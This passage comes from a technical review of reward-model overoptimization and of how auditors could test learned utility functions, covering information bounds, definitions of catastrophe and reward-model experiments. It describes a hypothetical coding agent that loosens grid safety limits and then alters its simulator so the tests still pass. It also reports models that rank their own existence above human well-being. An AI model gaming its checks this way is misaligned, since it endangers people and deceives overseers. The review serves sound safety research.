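| 1,000,000,000 | 6.54σ | 5.4 billion |

Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the ceiling by less than one standard deviation. Doubling the ceiling of 4.45σ would take about 80 quadrillion comparisons. Expert panels are near the top of the table, since the 26 participants in the heart-transplant study answered about 1,000 fitting questions in total.

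For the data to keep up with best-of-N, the number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to the number of candidates. But generating another million candidates costs far less than having experts judge another million pairs.

It is also possible to get fairly close to the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues describe a procedure that takes √(2M) outcomes and compares every pair, so 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 141 outcomes. When both budgets are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling, even if the answers contain random mistakes.

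### Testing the formula on language models

The same paper tests the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the experts, treating its scores as the true values. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's comparisons. They then used each small model to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average true score its selections reached at any number of candidates.

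For the smallest model, a curve proportional to √log M plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores. A curve based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line 57.1%. Across all model sizes and two optimization methods, the √log M curve explained 97.0% to 99.2%. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the answers, it explained 94.7% to 96.3% for the two sizes they tested.

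This is good evidence that returns diminish sharply. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy answers. If both curves match the results at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then the improvement from 600 to 30 billion would be 2.3 times the improvement from 600 to 300,000 with the square root, and 2.9 times without it. The researchers also let the height and slope of each curve vary freely, so the fit does not test whether gains stay below the ceiling.

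The experiment also violates the theory's central assumption, that the values of responses the large model has not compared are independent of everything in the training data. This matters for an audit. The test prompts did not appear in training, so the large model had compared none of the responses to them. Under the theory's assumption, selecting among those responses would have gained nothing. The small models did achieve gains, so they must have learned something that carried over between prompts. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough measure of this overlap. Returns still diminished about as the theory predicts.

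### How many bits a safe objective needs

In this model, a policy that pursues accidental high scores ends up with average outcomes, which are no worse than where it started. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that average outcomes could be a disaster, because the present state of the world is far better than a typical possible state.

Marklund and colleagues model a designer who fixes a proxy reward function, r̂, before the system learns how its environment works. The system then learns this completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward function, r*, gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. They ask how much information about r* the proxy must contain for the policy's expected true reward to reach a safety threshold, V†. They measure this information in bits, as the mutual information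 I(r*; r̂), and one answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit.

Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ d(V†, v) / p_att, where d(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The reference value v is roughly what the system would achieve by optimizing a reward function chosen with no knowledge of what people want. It is the average result plus half a standard deviation. The function d is zero when the threshold equals v and grows as the threshold rises above it.

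An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a system that fully understood its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. The bound uses p_att, the highest attainability of any outcome. The theorem assumes that the values of outcomes are independent of each other and unrelated to what is attainable.

Take a threshold of 0.5, a reference value of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

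d = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33,

and the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward.

A simple case from the paper shows why the bound divides by attainability. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the system will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The designer does not know which group it will be, so a 50% chance of a safe choice requires the top outcome to be safe in about half of all the groups. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group. Information about one group is useless for the others, so the designer needs at least 2.33 million bits in total, even though only one group will be attainable.

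At one bit per answer, 2.3 million bits is over 2,000 times what the heart-transplant panel could have supplied. It is also only about 0.3 megabytes, which a large company could probably collect. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one complete outcome, with every future prompt and log, might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

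However, the theorem concerns the number of bits needed to find a safe outcome, which can be far smaller than the number needed to describe one. If one outcome in a million is safe, finding one takes about 20 bits. Finding one takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare. They may be that rare among raw logs, since nearly every random string is meaningless. But most of those bits would then describe what ordinary logs look like, which a designer could learn from existing records without asking experts.

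### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold chosen between two reference points. The first is the best result of an uninformed policy, which uses no information about the environment or about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is the result of skilfully optimizing an uninformed reward function. A very capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world until it was unrecognizable.

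Under this definition, an agent must be competent to cause a catastrophe. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

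Later, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replaced both reference points. They now consider the earlier approach "problematic" because it depends on what a system with an unrelated goal would actually do, which is not obvious. The new definition uses:

- the baseline value, V_base, which is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the system
- the orthogonal value, V_orth, which is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to what people want and follows the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

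Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × V_orth + (1 − η) × V_base.

So η is the share of the difference between the two values that the system destroys. In the paper's small grid environment, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any result of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that breaks a vase also falls below the baseline, but only slightly. The paper's more realistic example is Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A world of random blocks would contain nothing of the city a player had spent years building, but it would still be better than a city designed to horrify them.

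This seems like an improvement because experts know the baseline well. In the planning example, the baseline is a gain of 0. But nobody has lived with a health system whose arrangement is unrelated to human needs. To say how catastrophic a loss of 500 would be, an auditor would need utilities for two outcomes outside the assessed range. The information bound above also uses the earlier definition.

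### Limited optimization can still help

A proxy with too little information for unlimited optimization may still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy containing no more than that many bits does better than every uninformed policy when it is optimized to a limited degree. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The system starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, and a penalty on divergence keeps it close to that starting point. If some of those policies are in fact better than others, a slightly informative proxy can tilt the choice towards the better ones.

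The theorem does not determine the right level of optimization, but Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget of about log(pM), beyond which the data cannot support further gains. Here p is a simplified stand-in for how well answers carry over to new situations. Using the exact expression in their bound, 10,000 comparisons would justify about 54,000 candidates if p is 1, but only about 56 if p is 0.001. An auditor would therefore need a good estimate of p to use this advice, and there is no obvious way to measure it.

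### Do outcomes share their value?

If the values of different outcomes were independent, learning that a gain of 100,000 life-years is good would tell us nothing about a gain of 99,999. This is implausible, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the independence assumption as a limitation. Their Theorem 2 relaxes it by dividing outcomes into cells, with the same value throughout each cell and independent values for different cells. The bound keeps its form, but p_att is now the highest attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the chance of reaching at least one outcome in it.

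They argue that this does not solve the designer's problem. They suppose that, in an environment without chance events, similar outcomes are equally attainable, so a system that can reach one outcome in a cell can reach all of them. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome. If each outcome has an attainability of one in a million, so does each cell, and the proxy still needs 2.3 million bits.

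The bound depends almost entirely on this assumption. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. The truth presumably lies between these two assumptions. A war might prevent every possible vaccination programme, but a shortage of nurses in one district would not prevent a programme in the next.

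The number of cells also limits the bound. Every result belongs to some cell, so with m cells at least one must have an attainability of 1/m or more, and the bound cannot exceed m × d(V†, v). For the 15,625 combinations of six attributes at five levels each, the bound would be at most about 36,000 bits, even if the value of every combination were independent. An attainability of one in a million is possible only if there are at least a million cells. The disagreement is therefore about whether there are a million kinds of outcome with unrelated values.

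One could reply that human values depend on only a few attributes, and that even the combinations of those attributes are related. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, comparing one more course of action than there are features can, in the best case, be enough to determine preferences over all the others. With six features, that means comparing seven courses of action. The comparisons have to be well chosen and record how strong each preference is.

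*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) supports the same reply more generally. It finds that learnability depends on a dimension of the class of possible reward functions, which is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every combination of results is possible. For weighted sums of six attributes, this dimension is at most six, however many outcomes there are. The paper builds its hard case from independent pairwise preferences, which suggests that independence is an unusually difficult assumption.

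The reply depends on knowing the attributes and how they combine. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* itself cautions that in practice people usually don't know whether the reward is a weighted sum. Leaving out an attribute can be worse than misjudging its weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that when resources are limited and every attribute uses some of them, optimizing a proxy that omits some attributes drives those attributes to their lowest possible levels.

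The harm from leaving a good out of the proxy depends on how low that good can fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, x and y, whose true value is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best total is 6.64, with equal amounts of each. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. If y had no lower limit, the total could also fall without limit.

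In the same example, a proxy that includes both goods but gives y twice its proper weight still yields a total of 6.47. Even with ten times the proper weight, the total is 5.05. This is encouraging for anyone who knows the right attributes but only their rough weights.

The result is less encouraging for other trade-offs. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. It proves that if any such outcome is very bad, there is a proxy that rewards every attribute and still leads to it. In one example, a restaurant system is rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The proof shows that such a proxy exists, but not that training is likely to produce it.

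## What do experiments with learned reward models show?

The proofs so far establish how much could go wrong when developers optimize an imperfect reward model. Experiments give some idea of what happens in practice, and whether developers could have predicted it from test results. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set has predicted results well when a system picks the best of a few outputs, but poorly when developers train the system on the reward model's scores.

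### A gold model in place of the experts

Asking people to judge every output of every policy is impractical, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between outputs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

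As optimization continued, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. For best-of-N, the change in gold score closely followed

d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system's parameters step by step to raise its average score, it followed

d(α − β log d).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly errors overtake it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak came at 100 candidates, selection would need about 5 million before it did worse than a random pick. The fitted decline is therefore much gentler than in the worst-case example earlier, where 1,000 candidates were already too many. (Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 candidates,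 so the 5 million is an extrapolation.)

Larger proxies and more data both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also suggested that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data. That would help auditors, but they described their evidence for it as weak.

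Later researchers have mostly kept the gold-model design and revised the conclusions. Huang and colleagues saw the decline with some reward models and not others, and Aouad and colleagues measured how slowly the peak rises with more data. The most important revision for an audit is that the curve depends heavily on which policy developers train with the reward model, so a reward model has no single curve. Gao and colleagues built their proxies and policies from one family of language models, so their experiment was unlikely to reveal this dependence.

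### Choosing the best of 16

The best evidence for fixed tests comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers also had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses from the same language model, on seven sets of tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the responses it chose was 0.87.

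This is a strong result, and it does not depend on a gold model, because a program can check the answers to most of the tasks. But choosing the best of 16 is mild optimization, with a coverage coefficient of about 8, compared with about 30,000 for the largest samples that Gao and colleagues used. The 113 reward models also ranged from poor to excellent, which raises the correlation. It would probably be lower among the few good models that an auditor is likely to compare.

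### Training on the scores

The same benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks before this training. The worst reward models gave worse results. But when a reward model came from the same line of models as the policy and had learned from similar prompts, any benchmark score between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about the same performance. That performance was close to the 60.3 that a sister model had reached by training directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

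Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly when used to train a policy. The researchers had built these reward models from Llama 3.1 Instruct, but the policy was a Tulu model. Both descend from the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training, yet this mismatch had the strongest effect the researchers found. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore advise developers to build their own reward model from a high-scoring model's recipe instead of using the finished model. Similarly, an auditor could conclude that approval of a reward model for one policy should not extend to another.

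Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found one reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below, and the size of each change depends on the gap. If every output the policy is likely to produce scores between 0.50 and 0.51, the policy hardly changes, even when the order is perfect.

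The relevant quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by 10. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong can be fast if it scores one good output far above everything else.

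To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth was therefore 100% accurate, but its variance was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. The true reward rose much more slowly when the policy was trained with this model than with less accurate ones.

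After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. There were only six reward models, and the researchers designed one of them to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation may not be typical. The result also concerns how quickly true reward rises. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under learned models and sometimes fell. For best-of-N, which depends only on how the reward model ranks outputs, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

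The five learned models also show that a fixed test set can mislead. The model trained only on the public dataset ranked 76.2% of the dataset's pairs correctly, the highest figure of the five, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy itself, the lowest. The model trained only on the policy's outputs ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. An auditor with only the dataset would have preferred the first model. Razin and colleagues report that models of that kind, accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on the policy's outputs, worked poorly for training and tended to produce high scores with low true reward.

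### Errors that help

A reward model's error in scoring an output can also speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five outputs. The best is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the other three −1 each. The policy starts with a 5% chance of producing the best output, a 50% chance of the mediocre one and a 45% chance of one of the other three, so its average reward is 0.

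In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the push on each output is its probability multiplied by the amount its reward exceeds the average. With the true rewards, this is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best output and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre output eight times as strongly and can get stuck there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the average falls to −0.9. The push on the best output rises to 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, the push on the mediocre one becomes negative, and the policy moves directly towards the best output.

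Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start. A wrong score has little effect on training if the policy almost never produces that output. The same is true if the wrong score is below the policy's average to begin with, unless the output is in fact the best one.

An auditor still should not welcome the helpful errors, because they help a particular policy from a particular starting point. A reward model that scores a decent plan as a disaster would mislead a planner with no better option. The harmless errors matter more in practice, since they lower a reward model's accuracy while changing little about the trained policy. But an error on a rare output is harmless only while that output stays rare, and best-of-N with many candidates can still find it.

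### Thirteen reward models and four policies

The same paper reports the most direct test of whether accuracy predicts the result of reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, three times per combination, and again used ArmoRM as the ground truth. They measured each reward model's accuracy on prompts from the training set and on RewardBench 2. The two tests used different prompts and responses, but ArmoRM determined the correct answers in both.

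The table below gives rank correlations calculated from the published scores. A rank correlation is 1 if more accurate reward models always gave larger gains, and −1 if they always gave smaller ones. The last two columns give the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

| Policy | Rank correlation, training prompts | Rank correlation, RewardBench 2 | Gain lost, training prompts | Gain lost, RewardBench 2 |
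|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.14 | −0.24 | 26% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.11 | −0.40 | 18% | 24% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | −0.21 | −0.89 | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.18 | 3% | 6% |

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse guide than accuracy on the training prompts for every policy. With only 13 reward models, a correlation between about −0.55 and 0.55 could easily be due to chance. The only clear result is therefore the −0.89 for OLMo, which means that more accurate reward models tended to give worse results. Accuracy on the training prompts was hardly useful either. Ignoring mistakes that the researchers' theory classes as harmless raised the correlation to about 0.3 and 0.4 for the two Llama policies and made almost no difference for the others.

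The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the gap between these figures and the 0.87 for best-of-16. Best-of-16 leaves the language model unchanged and uses only the order of the scores. The 113 reward models in that experiment also varied much more in quality than the 13 here, which were all between 78% and 86% accurate on the training prompts.

The losses in the last two columns are moderate, so a developer who chose the most accurate reward model would have done fairly well. An auditor who approves every model above some threshold could do much worse. One of the 13, internlm2-1.8b, ranked 82.8% of the pairs from the training prompts correctly, slightly above the median. It gave OLMo the largest gain of all, but it lowered the true reward of the smaller Llama model by 1.95, while each of the other 12 raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. It also lowered Qwen's by 0.97,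 while all the others raised it by at least 2.0. A GPT model that compared the Llama model's responses before and after training preferred the later ones only 0.9% of the time, so the drop was not specific to ArmoRM.

An 80% accuracy threshold would have included this model and excluded RM-Gemma-2B, which was 77.8% accurate and gave the second-largest gain for two of the four policies.

### A test of personal preferences

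*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about subjects such as art and lifestyle. Both responses in a pair are generally good, but only one meets the wishes of the user who asked. The researchers used six reward models to choose the best of 16 responses and to train a small language model. A larger language model then judged the results against each user's wishes.

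The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the final result was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. These figures do not support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The researchers point out that each accuracy figure is precise because it comes from roughly a thousand pairs, but the correlation is still based on only six models.

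The most accurate reward model came first in both tests. The least accurate, internlm2-1.8b, averaged 54% accuracy but came second in both. The same model had ruined two of the four policies in the other study.

The difference between selection and training was large here too. On questions about society, internlm2-20b was 67% accurate, and using it to choose the best of 16 responses raised the judge's score from 0.138 to 0.193. When the researchers trained the policy on internlm2-20b's scores instead, the judge's score was 0.009. Training with internlm2-1.8b, only 56% accurate on those questions, gave 0.337. The researchers had set the usual penalty on the policy's divergence to zero, so developers who keep the penalty should expect milder failures. The reward models also lacked the information about users that the judge had, so they could not detect some of what the judge rewarded.

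### How an expert audit differs

All of these experiments test rankings, not lotteries. The closest to a test of the spacing between scores is a group of 102 prompts in RewardBench 2 that have several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. To do well on them, a reward model must leave a wider gap between the scores of right and wrong answers than among the scores of the right ones. Comparing these gaps does not determine how large a risk of a wrong answer would be worth taking.

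Testing a reward model on held-out lotteries could reveal that it scores the plans a system usually proposes too close together and other plans too far apart, even if it ranks every plan correctly. The test would not reveal that a model shrinks every gap between scores by the same factor, but developers can correct for that by rescaling the scores.

Most of the experiments use another model, called a gold model, as the ground truth. A gold model can score every output the optimized policy produces, which experts cannot do. However, a gold model and a learned reward model can share mistakes, just as a reward model and an elicited standard can, and a shared mistake would count as a success in the experiment. Shang and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated part of their study with a second gold model and with a GPT judge. Their results are therefore less likely to depend on the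 peculiarities of ArmoRM, but all three judges are language models.

The outputs in these studies are mostly answers to ordinary requests, which people could judge if asked. None resembles the gain of 1,000 in the planning example, let alone a country that depends on automated care. Because the failures described above involved familiar kinds of outcomes, they are little help in estimating how much worse the results would be on unfamiliar ones.

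Another limitation is that a correlation describes how well accuracy ranks a collection of reward models. An auditor usually has one reward model and needs to know how badly a policy trained on it could turn out, and even a correlation of 0.87 sets no limit on that.

No published study appears to have tested a reward model on held-out lotteries and then optimized a policy against it. The closest studies each cover only one of these steps. Whitfill and Slocum tested a model on held-out judgements of magnitude. The heart-transplant researchers optimized an elicited utility function, but they measured success with the same function.

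### Lotteries put to language models

The one large set of experiments on lotteries concerns the preferences of language models themselves. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

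The researchers then offered lotteries as options. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility calculated from the lottery's outcomes. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, both when the researchers stated the probabilities and when the model had to supply its own, as with the winner of a future election.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices were consistent with one another, not whether they matched experts' choices. A model could satisfy the expected utility formula exactly while ranking every outcome in the opposite order to the experts. The researchers found models with largely coherent preferences that ranked the models' own existence above human well-being. They did not optimize a policy against the fitted utilities, so the experiment cannot show whether agreement on lotteries would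 have predicted the result of doing so.

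## Which held-out lotteries expose the disagreements that matter?

An auditor could run the missing experiment by testing a reward model on held-out lotteries and then observing how a policy trained on it behaves. Experts' time would limit the test. Participants in the heart-transplant study answered only about 50 questions each, and many lotteries picked at random would waste a question, because a held-out lottery exposes a disagreement only if the standard and the reward model predict different choices.

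Suppose the standard follows the exponential function from the planning example and the reward model follows the power function. If the auditor offers the experts a choice between a certain gain of 100 and some chance of gaining 1,000, the two functions predict different choices only when that chance is between 18% and 56%.

The disagreement must also affect the choice of plan. Suppose the alternative to the optimized plan is a certain gain of 100. If the optimized plan has a 30% chance of gaining 1,000, the two functions disagree about which option is better. If the chance is 80%, the optimized plan is better under both functions, so the auditor can leave the disagreement unsettled.

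Most published methods for choosing questions are meant for fitting a utility function or training a reward model. An auditor can also use them for testing, but should record the reward model's predictions before asking the questions. A lottery stops being held out once its answer has changed the standard or the reward model.

### Where uncertainty is widest

Chen and colleagues designed the maximum utility split method to shrink an ambiguity set with few questions. It has four steps:

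1. For every outcome between the worst and the best, find the highest and lowest utility that any function in the set gives it.
2. Pick the outcome with the widest gap between the two.
3. Offer the expert that outcome for certain or a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, with the chance of the best one set to the midpoint of the gap.
4. Discard every function that conflicts with the answer, and repeat.

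In the paper's example, outcomes and utilities both run from 0 to 1, and no utility function may rise faster than 10 per unit of outcome. The range of possible utilities is widest at an outcome of 0.1, where utility could be anything from 0.1 to 1. The first question is therefore a standard gamble between 0.1 for certain and a 55% chance of 1, with 0 otherwise. Because 0.55 is the midpoint of the range, either answer halves it. An older method picks the certain outcome at random. It might pick 0.7, where utility already has to be between 0.7 and 1, so the answer would rule out much less.

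Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated investment adviser that learns a client's utility function from occasional questions. They compared the weekly returns of its portfolios with those of the portfolios the client's true utility function would select. After 11 answers, the mean squared difference had fallen by 84% with their method and by 40% with random outcomes. The proven guarantee is much weaker. With a slope limit of 10, it takes about 4,400 questions to ensure an error below 0.1 everywhere on the curve.

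In the planning example, concavity limits the utility of 1,000 to between 1 and 8.2. The midpoint is 4.6, and at that value a 22% chance of 1,000 would be exactly as good as a certain 100. The auditor therefore starts by asking about a 22% chance. The questions would continue like this for an expert who values 1,000 at 3.0:

| Possible values of u(1,000) | Chance of 1,000 offered | Expert's choice |
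|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8.2 | 22% | certain 100 |
| 1 to 4.6 | 36% | gamble |
| 2.8 to 4.6 | 27% | certain 100 |
| 2.8 to 3.7 | 31% | certain 100 |
| 2.8 to 3.25 | 33% | certain 100 |

Five answers narrow the range from 7.2 to about 0.23.

Every lottery in the published method uses the two endpoints of a fixed interval, so the method would not have produced these questions. The auditor must add extreme outcomes by hand.

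Making 1,000 the top endpoint also changes the scale, so that the utility of 100 is between 0.12 and 1. Halving that range requires offering a 56% chance of 1,000 instead of 22%. (The widest gap on this scale is at a gain of 83, but the question there is almost the same.) An expert would take the 56% gamble under both the power function and, narrowly, the exponential one, so only the 22% question would distinguish between the two functions.

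Losses are harder because the method needs a lower limit on utility before it can find a midpoint. The assumed slope limit of 0.02 puts the utility of losing 500 between −10 and −6, so the first question compares no change with a lottery with an 11% chance of losing 500 and an 89% chance of gaining 100.

Chen and colleagues also extend the method to functions that are convex for losses and concave for gains. That version assigns utilities of −1, 0 and 1 to the worst loss, no change and the best gain. An analyst can freely choose only two values on a utility scale, so the third is a substantive assumption. Here it implies that an even chance of the worst loss or the best gain is exactly as good as no change. With endpoints of −500 and 1,000, that assumption would fix in advance how bad the loss is relative to the gain, which is what the auditor wanted to ask.

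The method also assumes that experts never make a mistake. Suppose the expert in the table wrongly takes the gamble in the first question. The range becomes 4.6 to 8.2, which excludes the true value of 3.0. Four correct answers then narrow it to between 4.6 and 4.83, so the result looks precise but is badly wrong. An auditor should repeat the first question if every later answer points to the bottom of the range, which is one sign of such a mistake.

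Zhang and colleagues offer an alternative that assumes only that more is never worse. They divide the interval at several breakpoints and treat each rise in utility between neighbouring breakpoints as a coordinate, so the utility functions that remain possible form a many-sided region. Each question cuts across the region's longest axis. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the results depended heavily on the initial breakpoints. With one choice of breakpoints, the first 31 questions did not lower the highest utility function still possible. Those tests used a smooth concave function, which favours Chen and colleagues' method.

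Neither method accounts for how the policy will use the answer. If the plan in dispute has a 30% chance of gaining 1,000, it is better than a certain 100 only if the utility of 1,000 is above 3.33. The questions in the table take four answers to settle this, but an auditor could have settled it with one by asking about a 30% chance.

### What could change the choice of policy

Regan and Boutilier choose questions by their possible effect on the policy. They work with Markov decision processes, in which a system repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward that depends on the action and the current state, and moves to another state with known probabilities. Each reward is uncertain but has a lower and an upper limit.

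Their criterion, minimax regret, has three parts. If V(π, u) is the value of policy π when u is the true utility function, then

- the regret of π under u is the highest value of V(π′, u) for any policy π′, minus V(π, u)
- the maximum regret of π is its largest regret under any u in the ambiguity set
- the minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

If that smallest maximum is 0.05, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 0.05, whichever function in the set is right. The calculation also identifies the rival policy that could beat the chosen one by the most.

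Each question asks whether a reward is at least b, the midpoint of its limits, and an interviewer can pose the question as a standard gamble. Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the reward with the largest gap between its limits, much as the maximum utility split does. "Current solution" multiplies each gap by how often the chosen policy or its rival receives that reward, then picks the reward with the largest product.

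Suppose one outcome has a utility gap of 0.5 and the chosen policy reaches it 2% of the time. Another has a gap of 0.2 and the policy reaches it 60% of the time. The first can change the policy's expected utility by at most 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, and the second by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. "Halve largest gap" leads to a question about the first outcome, while "current solution" leads to one about the second.

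Suppose the rival reaches neither outcome, and the policy leads it by 0.05 when both uncertain utilities are at their maximum. Only the second outcome could reverse the order. If the lead were 0.15, the two together could not reverse it, and the auditor would not need to ask about either.

Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 uncertain rewards. "Halve largest gap" reduced total uncertainty to 15.6% of the original. "Current solution" left 67.8% but reduced regret faster. It found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. Most rewards received no questions, and a few received up to eight.

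A second test involved sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Maximum regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. When the researchers based the questions on the policy with the best worst-case value, they covered 68%. In both tests, a computer used the true rewards to answer the questions without errors.

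These results are strong evidence that an auditor can leave most of a utility function uncertain and still find the right policy. The "current solution" rule could be improved by multiplying each gap by the difference in how often the two policies being compared reach the outcome. If the chosen policy and its rival both reach an outcome 60% of the time, its utility adds the same amount to both, so learning more about that utility cannot change which policy is better. The natural pair to compare is the policy developers trained on the reward model and the best available policy under the standard.

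The method needs a complete list of outcomes and their probabilities under each policy. An outcome missing from the list gets zero weight, however bad it is. If a listed outcome has no lower limit on its utility, its gap is infinite, so even a tiny probability ranks it first. That priority is sensible, but an infinite gap has no midpoint to ask about.

### Cases that nobody has seen

Another approach is to invent situations and ask people to judge them before any system gets there. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). It starts with a model of the environment, which researchers train on recorded behaviour without any human judgements. An optimizer then searches this model for hypothetical sequences of events, called trajectories,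 with four separate targets:

- disagreement among several reward models trained on the same answers
- a high predicted reward, to find bad behaviour that the reward model overrates
- a low predicted reward, to find more examples of danger
- novelty, meaning distance from everything a person has already judged.

A person labels each step of the resulting trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral. The researchers retrain the reward models on the new labels and repeat the process until the person is satisfied.

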